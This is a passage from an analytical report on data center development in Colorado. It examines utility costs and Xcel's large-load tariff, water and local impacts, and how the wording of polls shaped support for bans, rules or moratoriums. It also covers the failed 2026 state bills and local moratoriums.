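They probably won't, because the estimate assumes that developers finish all five and run them at full power year-round. Xcel Energy, the state's largest electricity provider with 1.6 million customers, has a lower forecast. It expects to need 950 megawatts of new generation over five years for data centers and other very large customers, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). These customers would still make up two-thirds of Xcel's new demand.

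That number is uncertain. In one six-month period in 2024 and 2025, seven potential data center customers wanting 4,000 megawatts withdrew their requests to Xcel, and more than a dozen new ones asked for 3,500. Developers approach several utilities to find the quickest connection, so many of the data centers behind these requests are never built.

A utility needs enough power plants and lines to meet its peak demand, typically on a hot summer evening. Data centers run day and night, so a new one raises that peak by most of its own demand unless the operator agrees to cut back. An advantage of this steady demand is that the equipment a utility builds for a data center rarely sits idle.

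Colorado's electricity supply is already tight, so respondents who wrote about a shortage of capacity were describing a real problem. *Can data center developers help Xcel Energy drive down emissions?* (Best, 2026) reports that Xcel suggested in March that it may want to keep two coal-burning units at Hayden open until 2030, instead of retiring them in 2027 and 2028. Jack Ihle, Xcel's vice president for data centers and large loads, said the worry was mostly about the near term and that the company expected to be in good shape later.

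### How a data center can raise other people's bills

Xcel's customers can't switch to a competitor, so a state regulator, the Colorado Public Utilities Commission (PUC), approves its prices. Xcel forecasts demand and asks the PUC to approve new power plants and lines. After building them, it recovers the cost, plus a return on the investment, through customers' bills. A new data center raises everyone else's bills if it pays less than the costs it adds, and lowers them if it pays more.

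The figures below are invented. They describe a utility that charges all its customers the same price per megawatt-hour and sells a data center an extra million megawatt-hours a year.

| Situation | Yearly cost | Sales (million MWh) | Price per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1,000 million | 10 | $100 |
| Data center needs little new equipment | $1,060 million | 11 | $96 |
| Data center needs a lot of new equipment | $1,150 million | 11 | $105 |
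| Utility builds the equipment, but the data center never opens | $1,150 million | 10 | $115 |

Colorado's utility regulator, the PUC, accepts in its *JTS Phase 1 Written Decision Summary* (2025) that the last two situations are real dangers. It found that large customers who hadn't committed to buying power "could significantly increase rates for existing customers." Xcel had asked to add up to 14,000 megawatts of capacity, which would have cost $22 billion, and the PUC approved about 6,000.

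Xcel has a reason to plan for more construction, since it earns a return on what it builds. In July 2026 it planned to invest $60 billion over five years across all the states it serves, and possibly $10 billion more, including plants and lines for data centers (Walton (2026), in *Xcel Energy on track for 3% retail sales growth this year*). By October the five-year plan had reached $70 billion (Penrod (2026), in *Xcel Energy rolls out $70B, 5-year capital plan focused on renewables*).

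### A separate rate for very large customers

The usual remedy is a "large-load tariff," a separate set of prices and contract terms for very large customers. Xcel proposed one in April 2026 after the Colorado Public Utilities Commission (PUC) ordered it to. According to the PUC's *Public Utilities Commission (PUC) Newsletter*, customers needing 50 megawatts or more would pay for the plants, substations and lines required to serve them, and would sign contracts of at least 15 years.

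They would also pay each month for at least 80% of the capacity they had reserved, whether they used it or not. Anyone who left early would owe all the remaining minimum bills. In the invented example, a data center that reserved power and never opened would pay 80% of the extra $150 million. The other customers would cover the remaining $30 million, and their price would be $103 instead of $115.

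The 50-megawatt threshold matters in Colorado. Xcel had wanted a 100-megawatt threshold for an earlier set of protections, which would have exempted future projects the size of CoreSite's in north Denver, but the PUC refused.

Consumer advocates mostly liked Xcel's proposal. Joseph Pereira, who directs the state's Office of the Utility Consumer Advocate, called it "a good framework," and Danny Katz of the consumer group CoPIRG wanted the PUC to "check Xcel's math."

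Fieldman (2026) did some of that checking in *Answer Testimony of Courtney C. Fieldman* for two nonprofits, the Southwest Energy Efficiency Project and Rewiring America. In one of four scenarios Xcel modeled, new customers reserve 2,000 megawatts and Xcel has to reinforce its transmission network for them. The work costs $124 million a year, but standard transmission charges bring in only $95 million.

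If other customers covered the missing $29 million equally, each of the 1.6 million would pay about $18 a year. Xcel says that under its new rate, large customers will pay at least the full cost they add, in which case households would pay none of it. The scenario assumes twice as much new demand as Xcel forecasts, but it covers only transmission, not power plants.

Fieldman also worries about customers who later reduce the amount of power they reserve. A data center could reserve 200 megawatts, wait for Xcel to build the equipment, then cut its reservation to 100 with two years' notice. Its minimum bill would fall even though the equipment would cost the same.

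This argument seems weaker, because the customer would also owe a one-time payment. If the minimum bill fell from $2 million a month to $1 million with ten years left on the contract, the payment would be $120 million, the same amount the customer would save through lower bills. The bigger gaps are probably the 20% of reserved capacity that the minimum bill leaves out and the years after the contract ends, since power lines usually last much longer than 15 years.

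The new rate had not taken effect when Magellan surveyed voters. In October, campaigners were still recruiting people to comment on it, using a guide called *LLT Public Comment Toolkit* (2026).

### Have data centers raised bills already?

Colorado voters had been hearing about higher bills. Xcel had asked for another $356 million a year from its electricity customers, which would add 9.9%, or about $9.94 a month, to the average household's bill. It wanted the increase to start in late August, about when Magellan began interviewing voters. According to the Colorado PUC's summary, Xcel said the increase was for infrastructure upgrades, wildfire prevention and renewable energy. Some of the infrastructure may serve data centers, but the request is not evidence that data centers caused the increase.

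Not every critic of data centers blames them for current bills. *New poll shows strong support for data center rules* (2026), from the environmental group Conservation Colorado, attributes the rise in bills to utility profits.

Regulators and lawmakers elsewhere also take the risk seriously. State regulators approved 29 large-load tariffs in 2025, and another 77 were pending in 36 states by April 2026. A Florida law that took effect in July states that a customer with a uniquely large load "imposes a disproportionate risk on the other ratepayers" (quoted in Guffey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Petition for a limited proceeding to approve large load tariff*). These rules show that officials expect a problem, but they don't show how much any household has paid.

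Data centers can also lower other customers' bills. *Google Data Center Deal Will Save Xcel Energy Customers* (Phillips, 2026), an article on an investment website, describes a contract between Google and Xcel that could save other customers up to $1.5 billion over 15 years. That forecast covers one deal with a very rich customer, and Colorado households shouldn't count on the same terms.

Strict rules could also drive data centers off the grid. Montalbano, writing for the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Xcel Energy Proposes Large-Load Tariff for Data Centers* that ratepayers could then end up paying more. In the invented example, the utility would lose the chance to cut the price to $96.

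Oracle is already building Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which will run off the grid on its own 2,500-megawatt plant. The company told The Colorado Sun that the project will never affect consumers' electricity prices. But the plant's application allows for 10 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Colorado's 2030 emissions target for electricity wouldn't apply to a self-contained plant like this, so the state could protect customers' bills and still end up with more pollution.

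Voters do seem to be wrong about *where* bills would rise. Wilson describes them as expecting higher costs in "nearby neighborhoods," but Xcel doesn't charge people more for living next to a data center. It spreads shared costs across its territory, which runs from Denver to Mesa County on the Utah border. Blocking a data center in one's own neighborhood therefore does nothing for one's bill if the developer builds elsewhere on Xcel's system. (A city that owns its utility, such as Colorado Springs, has fewer customers to share the cost, so location matters more there.)

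Concern about bills might ease if developers paid more. *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a survey in which three-quarters of respondents said they would be more supportive if developers offset local costs instead of raising them. Their answers about a hypothetical project may not predict their support for a real one.

### Water

According to Clark and Halsey, data center operators admit that concern about electricity is warranted but call concern about water overblown. A data center's water use depends mostly on how it gets rid of heat.

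Evaporative cooling works like sweat. Evaporating a liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so it takes about 1.5 liters to remove one kilowatt-hour. The federation uses an average of 1.8 liters for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. Real systems need more than 1.5 liters partly because operators have to drain some water to stop minerals from building up.

A closed-loop system pumps the same liquid around sealed pipes and cools it with fans or refrigeration, much like a car radiator. After the first filling it needs hardly any water, but it generally uses more electricity, especially on hot days. Two data centers in Colorado Springs, Novva and the proposed Project Taurus, aim to use no water for cooling.

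A data center that uses no water on site can still use water indirectly, through the electricity it buys. Coal plants and many gas plants boil water to drive turbines and evaporate more to cool the steam. The coal plant at Hayden, for example, has its own water rights. Wind turbines and solar panels need almost no water. A data center with closed-loop cooling that buys coal power may therefore just move its water use to another part of the state.

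The federation lists CoreSite's project in north Denver at 60 megawatts, with a reported maximum of 805,000 gallons of water a day. Coloradans each use about 73 gallons a day at home, so that maximum equals the home use of about 11,000 people. The table below uses the federation's figures to compare CoreSite and the five largest proposed projects with Colorado's 2.5 million households.

| Project | Electricity equal to | Water equal to |
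|---|---|---|
| CoreSite, 60 MW | 63,000 households (2.5%) | 4,600 households (0.2%) |
| Five largest projects, 1,977 MW | 2.1 million households (84%) | 128,000 households (5%) |

These are high estimates, based on full power all year, CoreSite's maximum water use every day, and average water use at the other five. They don't include water used at power plants.

Relative to household use, CoreSite's share of the state's electricity would be 14 times its share of the state's water. Yet Magellan's respondents were almost equally likely to say that data centers use too much electricity as to say they use too much water. These figures support the complaint about electricity much more strongly than the one about water.

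The Taxpayers Protection Alliance estimates that data centers accounted for 0.1% of all water consumption in Colorado in 2025. This is believable, since farms use most of the state's water and households only a small part. Nobody has measured the share directly, so the alliance combined the Brookings Institution's estimates of data center water use with a count of data centers and federal statistics on total consumption.

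Western voters were worried about water well before Magellan's survey. Colorado College's *Mountain West Voters Show Growing Concerns Over Public Land Protections* (2026) reports on the college's annual Conservation in the West poll, the source of the 80% who called data centers a threat to water. A Republican and a Democratic pollster together interviewed 3,419 registered voters in eight states, including at least 400 in Colorado. Westword reports that the water questions covered six of those states, including Colorado.

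General worry about water might explain the 80%, because 87% in the same poll were concerned about inadequate supplies. Someone who already fears a shortage will probably see any large new user as a threat, however small its share of the water. The summer's heat and campaign ads can't explain the result, because the interviews took place in January.

### Small shares and large local effects

Data centers can use a tiny share of the state's water and still have a large local effect, because each town depends on particular rivers, wells and pipes. A farmer's irrigation water on the Eastern Plains, for example, can't fill a reservoir above Denver.

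In Denver, which has more than 700,000 people, CoreSite's maximum water use is like adding 1.5% to the population. In a town of 10,000, the same data center would more than double household water use. Its demand would also peak in hot weather, when people water their lawns and rivers may be low. So the alliance's 0.1% figure and a small town's alarm can both be reasonable.

Noise and exhaust are even more local. CoreSite's site is across the street from an elder care facility, an affordable housing complex, a park and a health center. Testing a data center's backup generators pollutes the air nearby. Colorado's noise limits use a scale that gives little weight to low-frequency sounds, and the federation says this understates a data center's hum by more than 10 decibels. So residents who complain about the noise may be right even if the building is within the legal limit.

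Better measurements would settle some of these arguments. Colorado doesn't require data centers to report how much electricity and water they use, so the alliance had to rely on estimates and the federation on stated capacities. The number of data centers is also uncertain, with one energy analyst counting about 60 and the federation 68. Nebraska's legislature unanimously passed a reporting law in April 2026.

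Planners have also misjudged where data centers would be built. In Big Pivots' *How to View Denver’s Proposed Moratorium on Data Centers*, Allen Best recalls Denver Water telling him a couple of years earlier that it didn't expect many data centers, and that they would be on the edge of the metropolitan area. CoreSite is now building one in the middle of Denver.

### Jobs and taxes

Voters dismissed the economic benefits, which are real but mostly temporary. The federation estimates that the 17 proposed projects could create 28,696 construction jobs and generate $144 million in tax revenue over ten years. Zachary Esquibel of the electricians' union in Denver has called data centers one of the most significant job creators in the modern economy, especially for skilled trades. Union members would do much of the wiring, so they have the most to gain.

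Data centers employ few people after construction. The federation says a 100-megawatt data center has 43 permanent jobs, typically low-paid work such as security and cleaning. If jobs rise in proportion to size, which is uncertain, CoreSite's data center would have only about 26, though it could use as much electricity as 63,000 homes.

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warns that moratoriums would deprive Colorado of "high-wage jobs, and critical tax revenue." The claim about jobs fits the construction phase better than the permanent jobs, and the tax revenue depends on what governments give up to attract the projects.

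One of the failed 2026 bills would have exempted data centers from all sales tax if they invested at least $250 million and created as few as ten permanent jobs. If a data center spent only the minimum, all of it on taxable equipment, Colorado would give up $7.25 million in state sales tax at the 2.9% rate, or $725,000 for each of the ten jobs. Some of the money would go to land and wages, so the cost per job would be lower.

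The federation's $144 million is also modest, at about $6 a year per Colorado household. The federation doesn't break the figure down by project or say whether it has subtracted tax breaks, so CoreSite's own contribution after tax breaks is unclear.

The total may be too low. Officials in Logan County, in northeastern Colorado, expect a proposal for a data center that could be worth $15 billion. If the developer spent a third of that on equipment and paid the usual state sales tax, this one project would bring in $145 million, as much as the federation expects from all 17. The county, which mainly grows winter wheat, could also collect property tax on the data center. People there have much more to gain than most of the voters Magellan surveyed, who would get little of the money and might share the cost of the power lines.

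## Do voters want a ban, or stricter rules?

When Magellan asked what local governments should do about data center projects, 55% of voters chose a construction ban and 26% chose new zoning rules, Wilson reports. In total, 81% want local governments to restrict data centers in some way.

More voters oppose a data center in their own city or town (82%) than support a ban. Even if every ban supporter is among those opponents, 27% of voters oppose a local data center without choosing a ban, or about a third of all opponents. Some of them may think a ban violates landowners' rights, or trust their council to reject bad projects individually.

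### Choosing one option

Flaherty says the question was about "the best path forward for local governments weighing a project." The overview doesn't list the options, and Wilson names only two of them. Voters almost certainly had to pick one. If they could have picked several, far more than 26% would have chosen zoning rules, since few people who dislike data centers object to regulating them.

If the survey's other options didn't include a moratorium, voters who wanted a pause had to choose between a permanent ban and rules without a pause, and many would have picked the ban. The two known options also overlap. Boulder County now limits data centers to 50 kilowatts, which is a rule about size, but VandenEinde calls it a ban. A voter who wanted that policy could reasonably have chosen either option.

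Voters who pick their favorite option from a list may also accept others, which separate questions about each option would show. Other polls on halting construction give an idea of how much this matters. In Oregon, two-thirds of voters supported temporarily blocking new AI data centers, according to VanderHart (2026). In the Milltown poll, 49% supported a moratorium, 16% opposed one and 27% neither supported nor opposed one, Axios reports.

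Support for a moratorium was much lower in the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Morning Consult surveyed 2,202 registered voters for the poll in July. Respondents had to choose between a moratorium and "clear rules," and 57% chose the rules.

| Poll | Alternative to a halt | Support for a halt or ban |
|---|---|---|
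| Oregon, July | None | About 67% |
| Magellan, Aug.–Sept. | Zoning rules, other options | 55% |
| Milltown, May | None, but a neutral answer | 49% |
| ARI, July | Detailed rules, or neither | 23% |

National opposition to data centers was rising between May and July, so a change of opinion can't explain why the moratorium did 26 points worse in the ARI poll than in Milltown's. The more likely reason is the alternative ARI offered, which was a set of rules that came with transparency, community input, "public benefit funding" and protection from higher electric bills, and would allow only "responsible" data centers. ARI gave no reasons for the moratorium. Respondents had also just answered questions about making data centers disclose their electricity use and pay for grid upgrades, so the benefits of rules were fresh in their minds. ARI wants a "Data Center Bill of Rights" along these lines,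 so it had a motive to present rules attractively.

If anything, Magellan's alternative to a ban was probably too weak. "New zoning rules" sounds bureaucratic, and a city's zoning code can't set electricity prices, so someone worried about electricity bills had little reason to choose it.

The relative appeal of stricter rules and a halt may also have changed over time. In December 2025, when Americans were about evenly split on having a data center in their community, *Views of AI and data centers* (Cousens, Smith and Russell, 2025) tested two replies to an argument for building more of them. A reply about protecting consumers and making tech companies pay their share had a net approval (approval minus disapproval) of +44 points, compared with +4 for a reply about slowing or stopping construction. The first reply had more appealing wording, but the second would probably score higher now.

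### The 91% who want "common-sense rules"

A Colorado poll from April 2026 seems to conflict with Magellan's. In Conservation Colorado's *Ninety-one percent of Colorado voters support common-sense rules for data center development* (2026), 91% of 800 likely voters agreed that the state should adopt "common-sense rules to protect rate payers, communities, and our natural resources" from "unrestricted data center growth," and 9% disagreed.

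The statement is hard to disagree with, because few people want rules that defy common sense, and anyone who disagreed would seem to favor unrestricted growth and oppose clean air. The two answers also add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no way to say they were unsure. People's tendency to agree with poll statements can't fully explain the result, since 23% of the same respondents disagreed with a statement blaming corporate profits for rising bills.

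The polling firm Global Strategy Group carried out the survey for Conservation Colorado, an environmental group. Conservation Colorado published the results while urging legislators to pass SB26-102, one of the two data center bills that later died. The bill would have limited diesel generators, made data centers report their water use and required large ones to secure their own renewable energy. The statement didn't mention any of these provisions. Someone could agree with it and still oppose the renewable energy requirement, so the 91% agreement is weak evidence of support for the bill.

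A voter can also want rules and a ban. If opinion stayed about the same between April and August, at least 46% of voters would have given both answers:

91 + 55 − 100 = 46

That is more than four in five of those who chose a ban. They may see a ban as the strictest of the common-sense rules. A few of the 9% may have disagreed because they thought rules would let data centers in.

Support for regulated data centers also depended on the alternative offered within a single online poll of 1,007 likely voters in June. AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports that 74% preferred a data center with AI safety rules to one without them, while 6% preferred the one without. But when the choice was between a data center with safety rules and no data center, 47% supported the regulated one. The 27-point difference came from people who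 wanted rules only if they had to have a data center.

The Center Square's *Local governments should be cautious about data center approvals* describes another poll question that didn't offer a ban as an option. Nationally, 62% thought local governments should be cautious about new data centers, and 24% thought they should encourage them. Anyone who wanted a ban would presumably have picked "cautious," so the result makes the public seem less opposed to data centers than it is.

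### Cleaner power and safer AI

The 55% could shrink if a developer offered terms that many opponents would accept. Several groups have tested this, usually with terms they favor themselves.

Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, has published two such polls. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) reports an online survey of 5,428 people from around the start of February. They opposed data centers that run on fossil fuels by 16 points and supported ones that run on clean energy by 25 points.

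Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) describes the second poll, from April, which asked respondents about a data center in their own community. At first, 35% supported one and 44% opposed it. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 31 points if the data center used clean energy instead of fossil fuels.

Net figures like these make changes look large, because each person who switches sides counts twice. If the undecided share stays the same, a 40-point change from −9 to +31 means that only one voter in five switched sides.

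Some of the switchers seem to have responded to the word "clean" more than to the energy source itself. When the data center would run on clean energy, the share who expected it to help their utility bills or have no effect on them rose from 35% to 53%. Cheap wind and solar could justify part of that increase, but a data center that runs on wind uses as much electricity as any other and still needs power lines.

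The AI Policy Institute, which promotes AI regulation, found a similar effect when it asked about AI safety rules instead of electricity. Without AI-specific rules, 21% of respondents would allow a data center in their community and 57% would keep it out. With safety rules, 47% would allow it and 38% would not.

In Texas, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that 800 likely voters split 46% to 45% on a nearby data center when its owners made commitments, and favored it by 55% to 34% when it also brought jobs, school revenue and lower bills (Brown, 2026, *Texas Statewide Data Centers Polling Memo*). The memo names no client, but much of it praises Republican Governor Greg Abbott's data center plan, which 82% supported and 9% opposed.

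| Poll | Less attractive offer | Net support | More attractive offer | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | Fossil fuels | −16 | Clean energy | +25 |
| Global Strategy Group | No power source given | −9 | Clean energy | +31 |
| AI Policy Institute | No AI-specific rules | −36 | AI safety rules | +9 |
| Brown | Commitments only | +1 | Commitments and benefits | +21 |

Brown concludes that Texans want guardrails, not a ban. But 75% of respondents wanted to "slow down until protections exist," and Republicans favored this by 64% to 27%. That is close to a moratorium, so at least some of those voters would probably support one.

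The Texas package might not win a majority in Colorado. In the Texas Politics Project's August poll, 30% of Texas voters supported a data center in their community when asked without conditions. Cygnal's final figure is 25 points higher, at 55%, although the two polls also differ in other ways. At most 18% of Colorado voters support a data center in their city or town, so if the same package added 25 points there, support would be no more than 43%.

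### Paying for power, or paying residents

The condition developers discuss most is paying for their own electricity. In the ARI poll, 58% would let a project go ahead if it disclosed its electricity use, paid for the infrastructure it needed and went through a public review, while 24% would still stop it. In *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, Chalfant (2026) reports for the news outlet Semafor that AI companies can "soften" support for statewide moratoriums by promising to pay related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. This finding is closer to Magellan's question than most of these results because it concerns stopping construction in general. However, a majority could still support a moratorium after such promises.

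Nevada Public Radio's *A new study shows public opposition to data centers could change* (2026) covers the survey in which about three-quarters of people said they would be more supportive of data centers if developers offset local electricity costs. Yale researchers produced the survey with Rewiring America, a nonprofit that promotes electric homes. The nonprofit's Kristin Eberhard suggested that developers could pay for residents' heat pumps, rooftop solar panels and batteries, all of which her organization wants more people to have. Someone who goes from strongly opposed to somewhat opposed would count as more supportive but might still vote for a ban.

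Cheaper electricity may not be enough to win support, either. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,000 people in which worries about a community's quality of life were twice as important as electricity prices in explaining support. A developer can pay for a substation more easily than it can make a data center quiet.

In a June 2026 University of Virginia survey of 3,200 adults, people who didn't support a local data center said how large a one-time tax rebate they would need to support one. The median was $10,000, rising to $50,000 for people with household incomes above $150,000. Another 22% of the nonsupporters, or about 18% of all adults, would accept only payments above $1 million.

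If people meant what they said, paying each resident $10,000 would win over half of the nonsupporters and bring total support to about 59%. The university estimates this would cost $240 million in a county of median size. That is 1.6% of the $15 billion that the data center expected in Logan County could be worth. In Denver, which has more than 700,000 people, it would cost over $7 billion.

But the question was what rebate would make people "willing to say that you support" the project. Some people might say they support the data center in exchange for the money and still dislike it. Others may have named a high price to say no.

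UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes two experiments that look further into people's reasons. One tested which kinds of investment the public would prefer from developers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions and measured their opinions before and after. Random assignment makes the four groups alike on average, so a difference in how much their opinions change should come from the conditions. Measuring each person twice also shows whether someone changed sides or had supported data centers all along. The institute's overview doesn't give the results.

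The other experiment compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. The institute concludes that people judged those three on their own pros and cons, but judged data centers as part of the AI industry. Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, adds that data centers drew more opposition than even nuclear plants, and attributes this opposition to distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government.

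This can't describe all of Colorado's data center opponents, since some of them don't dislike AI. Where it does, a developer's promises win less support than the polls suggest, because residents at a public hearing have to believe the company, while poll respondents only have to imagine a data center that runs on clean energy.

### Why opinions may change back

The most optimistic claims about persuasion come from the Rainey Center, which wants to make data centers more acceptable. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,010 registered voters, of whom 29% viewed data centers favorably and 48% unfavorably. Respondents were told that modern data centers recycle water much as car washes do, and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. 37% said this made them more supportive and 6% said less, a net shift of +31 points. When the Rainey Center tested a water message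 in March, the net shift was +20 points.

There are several reasons to doubt the memo's claim that this proves opposition rests on misinformation and "crumbles when voters get the facts."

Fifty-seven percent said the message hadn't changed their view or that they weren't sure. The 37% who said it had were judging their own change of mind, just after reading a reason to change it. The memo doesn't include how many people viewed data centers favorably at the end.

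All eight of the center's arguments for data centers also had positive net scores, from +24 to +37, including a warning that the Chinese government might get access to people's family photos. Since every argument succeeded, the question format probably explains part of these scores.

The top-scoring argument, that new data centers bring their own power and recycle their water, also doesn't fit every project in Colorado. CoreSite's project gets its power from the grid and may use a lot of water, and people at a Denver council meeting would quickly bring it up in response.

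People in a local fight hear both sides, not just one as in a survey, and they also argue about things that no message test includes, such as who approved the project and whether officials hid it. KSL reports that Utah's former lead AI policy analyst told the Deseret News that the handling of the Stratos Project had "all the hallmarks of a bad deal." Sam Chen, a Republican strategist quoted in POLITICO's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026), thinks data centers sound fine to people until they find out about the water and power.

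In Climate Power's April poll, voters in rural counties with disputed data centers were far more opposed to one in their community than voters overall. Clean energy won over fewer of them, though still a majority. City and suburban voters in disputed areas answered much like voters overall. The rural counties may have had disputes because people there were already hostile to data centers.

Several large developers have already made one of these promises. On March 4, 2026, they signed a pledge with the White House to pay the full cost of the new power plants they need. In Rainey's May survey, 56% liked the idea, but only 9% had heard about the signing, and 61% wanted Congress to make the pledge binding.

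Opposition kept rising anyway in surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center and others. In POLITICO's poll, opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. Brookings' *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* calls it "far from clear" that the pledge will reduce opposition. The rise doesn't prove that such promises fail, because so few people know about the pledge. But hardly anyone hears the message outside a message test, where every respondent hears it.

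Rainey's own surveys show the same contrast. While its water message was getting better results, voters were moving the other way on a related question. In February, those who wanted to put local concerns about electricity and water first had a 10-point lead over those who wanted to make building easier. By May, the lead was 20 points.

### A better test

A more realistic test would use an actual proposal, with the developer's name, the size of the project, and the terms in the contract. Researchers would ask a large sample of residents whether the city should approve it, then randomly divide them into three groups. One would see the developer's case, another would see that case and the opponents' reply, and the third would see neither. Everyone would answer the same question again that day and a month later. If support rose only in the first group, or faded within a month, the gain from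 the developer's message would be a poor guide to a council vote.

Magellan's Proposition HH survey was a little like this, and voters' answers after reading about the measure came much closer to the election result than their first answers did. So opinions measured right after people learn about an issue can predict a vote fairly well, at least if the information resembles what the campaigns later tell them.

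### How firm is the 55%?

The majority for a ban isn't firm, because a modest difference in who answered Magellan's texts could account for it. If text surveys overstate opposition to data centers by 14 points, the largest effect that seems plausible, 41% of voters would choose a ban.

The ban's lead over zoning rules looks much more reliable for the question Magellan asked. Supporters of a ban would have to have been more than twice as willing to respond as supporters of zoning rules for a true tie to appear as 55% to 26%. But the lead depends on the alternative offered, and enforceable rules about bills, water and noise would be a stronger alternative than "new zoning rules."

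Even with favorable conditions attached, 24% of voters in the ARI poll, 34% in Cygnal's and 38% in the AI Policy Institute's still wanted to keep a data center out. Colorado voters are probably three to seven points more opposed than voters nationally, so roughly 30% to 45% of them would want to refuse data centers whatever the developer offered. The rest of the 55% might accept strict rules if they believed that someone would enforce them.

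## What have Colorado's governments done about data centers?

Colorado's legislature could have written enforceable rules for data centers in 2026, but it passed neither of the two rival bills before it. It did replace the state's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems with a narrower one. Cities and counties have made their own choices about data centers, ranging from a five-year moratorium in one small town to a $19 million tax rebate in Douglas County, south of Denver.

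### The two state bills

Senate Bill 102, the regulatory bill, was sponsored by two Democrats, Senator Cathy Kipp of Fort Collins and Representative Kyle Brown of Louisville. The Colorado General Assembly's *Large-Load Data Centers* (2026) gives the bill's threshold as a peak load above 30 megawatts for one new data center, or above 60 for several together. CoreSite's first building in north Denver, at about 18 megawatts, would have fallen below the threshold, but the finished campus would have exceeded it.

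According to Watson and Nolan (2026), two lawyers writing in Law Week Colorado, the bill would have required each of these data centers to buy or generate enough renewable electricity to match everything it used in a year, starting in 2031. The state's utility regulator, the PUC, would also have decided whether they could do this hour by hour, which is much harder. Under annual matching, a data center can run on gas power all night and make up for it by buying extra solar power at noon. Hourly matching requires it to cover its nighttime use with wind, batteries or something else that works in the dark.

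To protect other customers, operators would have had to pay for the infrastructure they needed and either sign utility contracts of at least 15 years or pay upfront. Xcel's proposed rate for very large customers has the same 15-year minimum, so the PUC may give households on Xcel's system some of this protection anyway.

In neighborhoods that the state considers disproportionately affected by pollution and other harms, the bill would also have required developers to pay for an independent study of the combined impacts, hold public hearings and sign an agreement on benefits for the community. KSUT's *Colorado lawmakers reject environmentalist-backed effort to regulate data centers* (2026) points out that CoreSite didn't have to do this in Elyria-Swansea, the neighborhood where it is building. The land was already zoned for industry, so the Denver City Council never voted on the project.

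Representative Alex Valdez of Denver and Senator Kyle Mullica of Thornton, also Democrats, sponsored House Bill 1030 out of the opposite worry, that data centers would go to Wyoming or Texas. The bill would have exempted data centers from state sales and use tax for 20 years, with a possible ten more. To qualify, a company would have had to invest $250 million within five years and create jobs paying at least 110% of the local average wage, or about $46.65 an hour around Denver, according to The Colorado Sun. It would also have had to use closed-loop or similar cooling and avoid raising other customers' costs.

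The two bills therefore overlapped more than their supporters implied. Both set conditions on clean energy, water and electricity costs. The main difference was that one bill imposed them on every large data center and the other only on companies that wanted the tax break.

Valdez's bill died first, on May 7. Valdez chaired the House Energy and Environment Committee, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1030* (2026). Valdez had rescheduled the hearing three times and brought an amendment with stronger environmental conditions, but didn't have the votes, and asked the committee to kill the bill by postponing it indefinitely. The committee agreed by 11 to 2.

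Over the following weekend, Kipp proposed a compromise version of Senate Bill 102 that added a tax break. Only two companies a year could win one, for 15 years each, by competing on criteria such as clean energy, water efficiency and job quality. This version didn't win enough support either. On May 11 Kipp asked for the bill to be postponed indefinitely, and a Senate committee voted 9 to 0 to do so. The Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2026) lists Mullica, who had sponsored the rival bill, among the nine. The unanimous vote is a poor guide to how many senators disliked the proposal, because Kipp had already given up on it.

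Valdez blamed environmentalists for the deadlock, saying "nothing satisfied the 'enviro' coalition." Kipp's account partly supports this. In the Pagosa Daily Post's *Why Did the Data Center Bill Have to Die?*, Kipp recalls hearing from many groups and people who wanted no incentive and "would have preferred a moratorium or even a ban." Representative Junie Joseph of Boulder called for a moratorium at the hearing on Valdez's bill, arguing that highly automated facilities use public resources and create few lasting jobs.

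Those legislators and activists held a fairly common view, if Magellan's figure of 55% support for a construction ban is roughly right. Someone who would rather have no data centers gains little from a bill that regulates them, and loses something if the bill also subsidizes them. The industry also had reason to hold out, because existing law had no special rules for it. Kiowa County Press' *Both Colorado data center bills rejected in final days* counts 196 lobbyists working on one or both bills for 150 clients, which is unlikely to have made a last-minute compromise easier.

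### Local moratoriums and limits

Most details in this table come from Wilson (2026), *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development*. All adoption dates are in 2026.

| Place | Adopted | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Larimer County | In force by February | No new applications; extended to August, then to February 2027 |
| Denver | May 18 | No new permits or site plans until May 21, 2027 |
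| Jefferson County | Extended on May 19 | Until March 2027 |
| Boulder County | Early June | Six months, then a permanent 50-kilowatt limit |
| Longmont | June | Cap of 100 megawatts, or 5% of the region's grid |
| Broomfield | July | 18 months, for data centers of 10 megawatts or more |
| Lochbuie | July | Five years |
| Woodland Park | By August | 18 months |
| Monument | By August | Six months |
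| Aurora | November 23 | Until September 2027, in most of the city |

Longmont's measure is a cap on size, not a pause, so a developer with a smaller project can still apply there.

Denver's moratorium matters most, because about 50 of the state's data centers are in the city. Mayor Mike Johnston announced in February that the city would consider one, and the council approved it unanimously three months later. It doesn't stop the building CoreSite is constructing, but Bhakta (2026), in *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*, reports that it blocks the two others planned for the same campus. The first phase needs about a quarter of the project's power, so the moratorium is delaying the buildings that would use the other three-quarters. Some neighbors complain that the city acted too late, but that is true only of the first building.

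Officials mostly said they needed time to write rules. Jefferson County's commissioners noted that their zoning code doesn't clearly define a data center, and that the closest definition in it is almost 50 years old. Catharine Nakai, a council member in Woodland Park, worried instead that a careless definition would stop a Walmart or Safeway from having a server room.

The rules usually exempt data centers below a certain size, but that size varies widely among Colorado's governments. Logan County's permit rules start at 1 megawatt, Broomfield's moratorium starts at 10, and the failed Senate bill would have started at 30. Boulder County's threshold is 50 kilowatts, which a single rack of the newest AI chips can exceed, so the county has in practice banned AI data centers.

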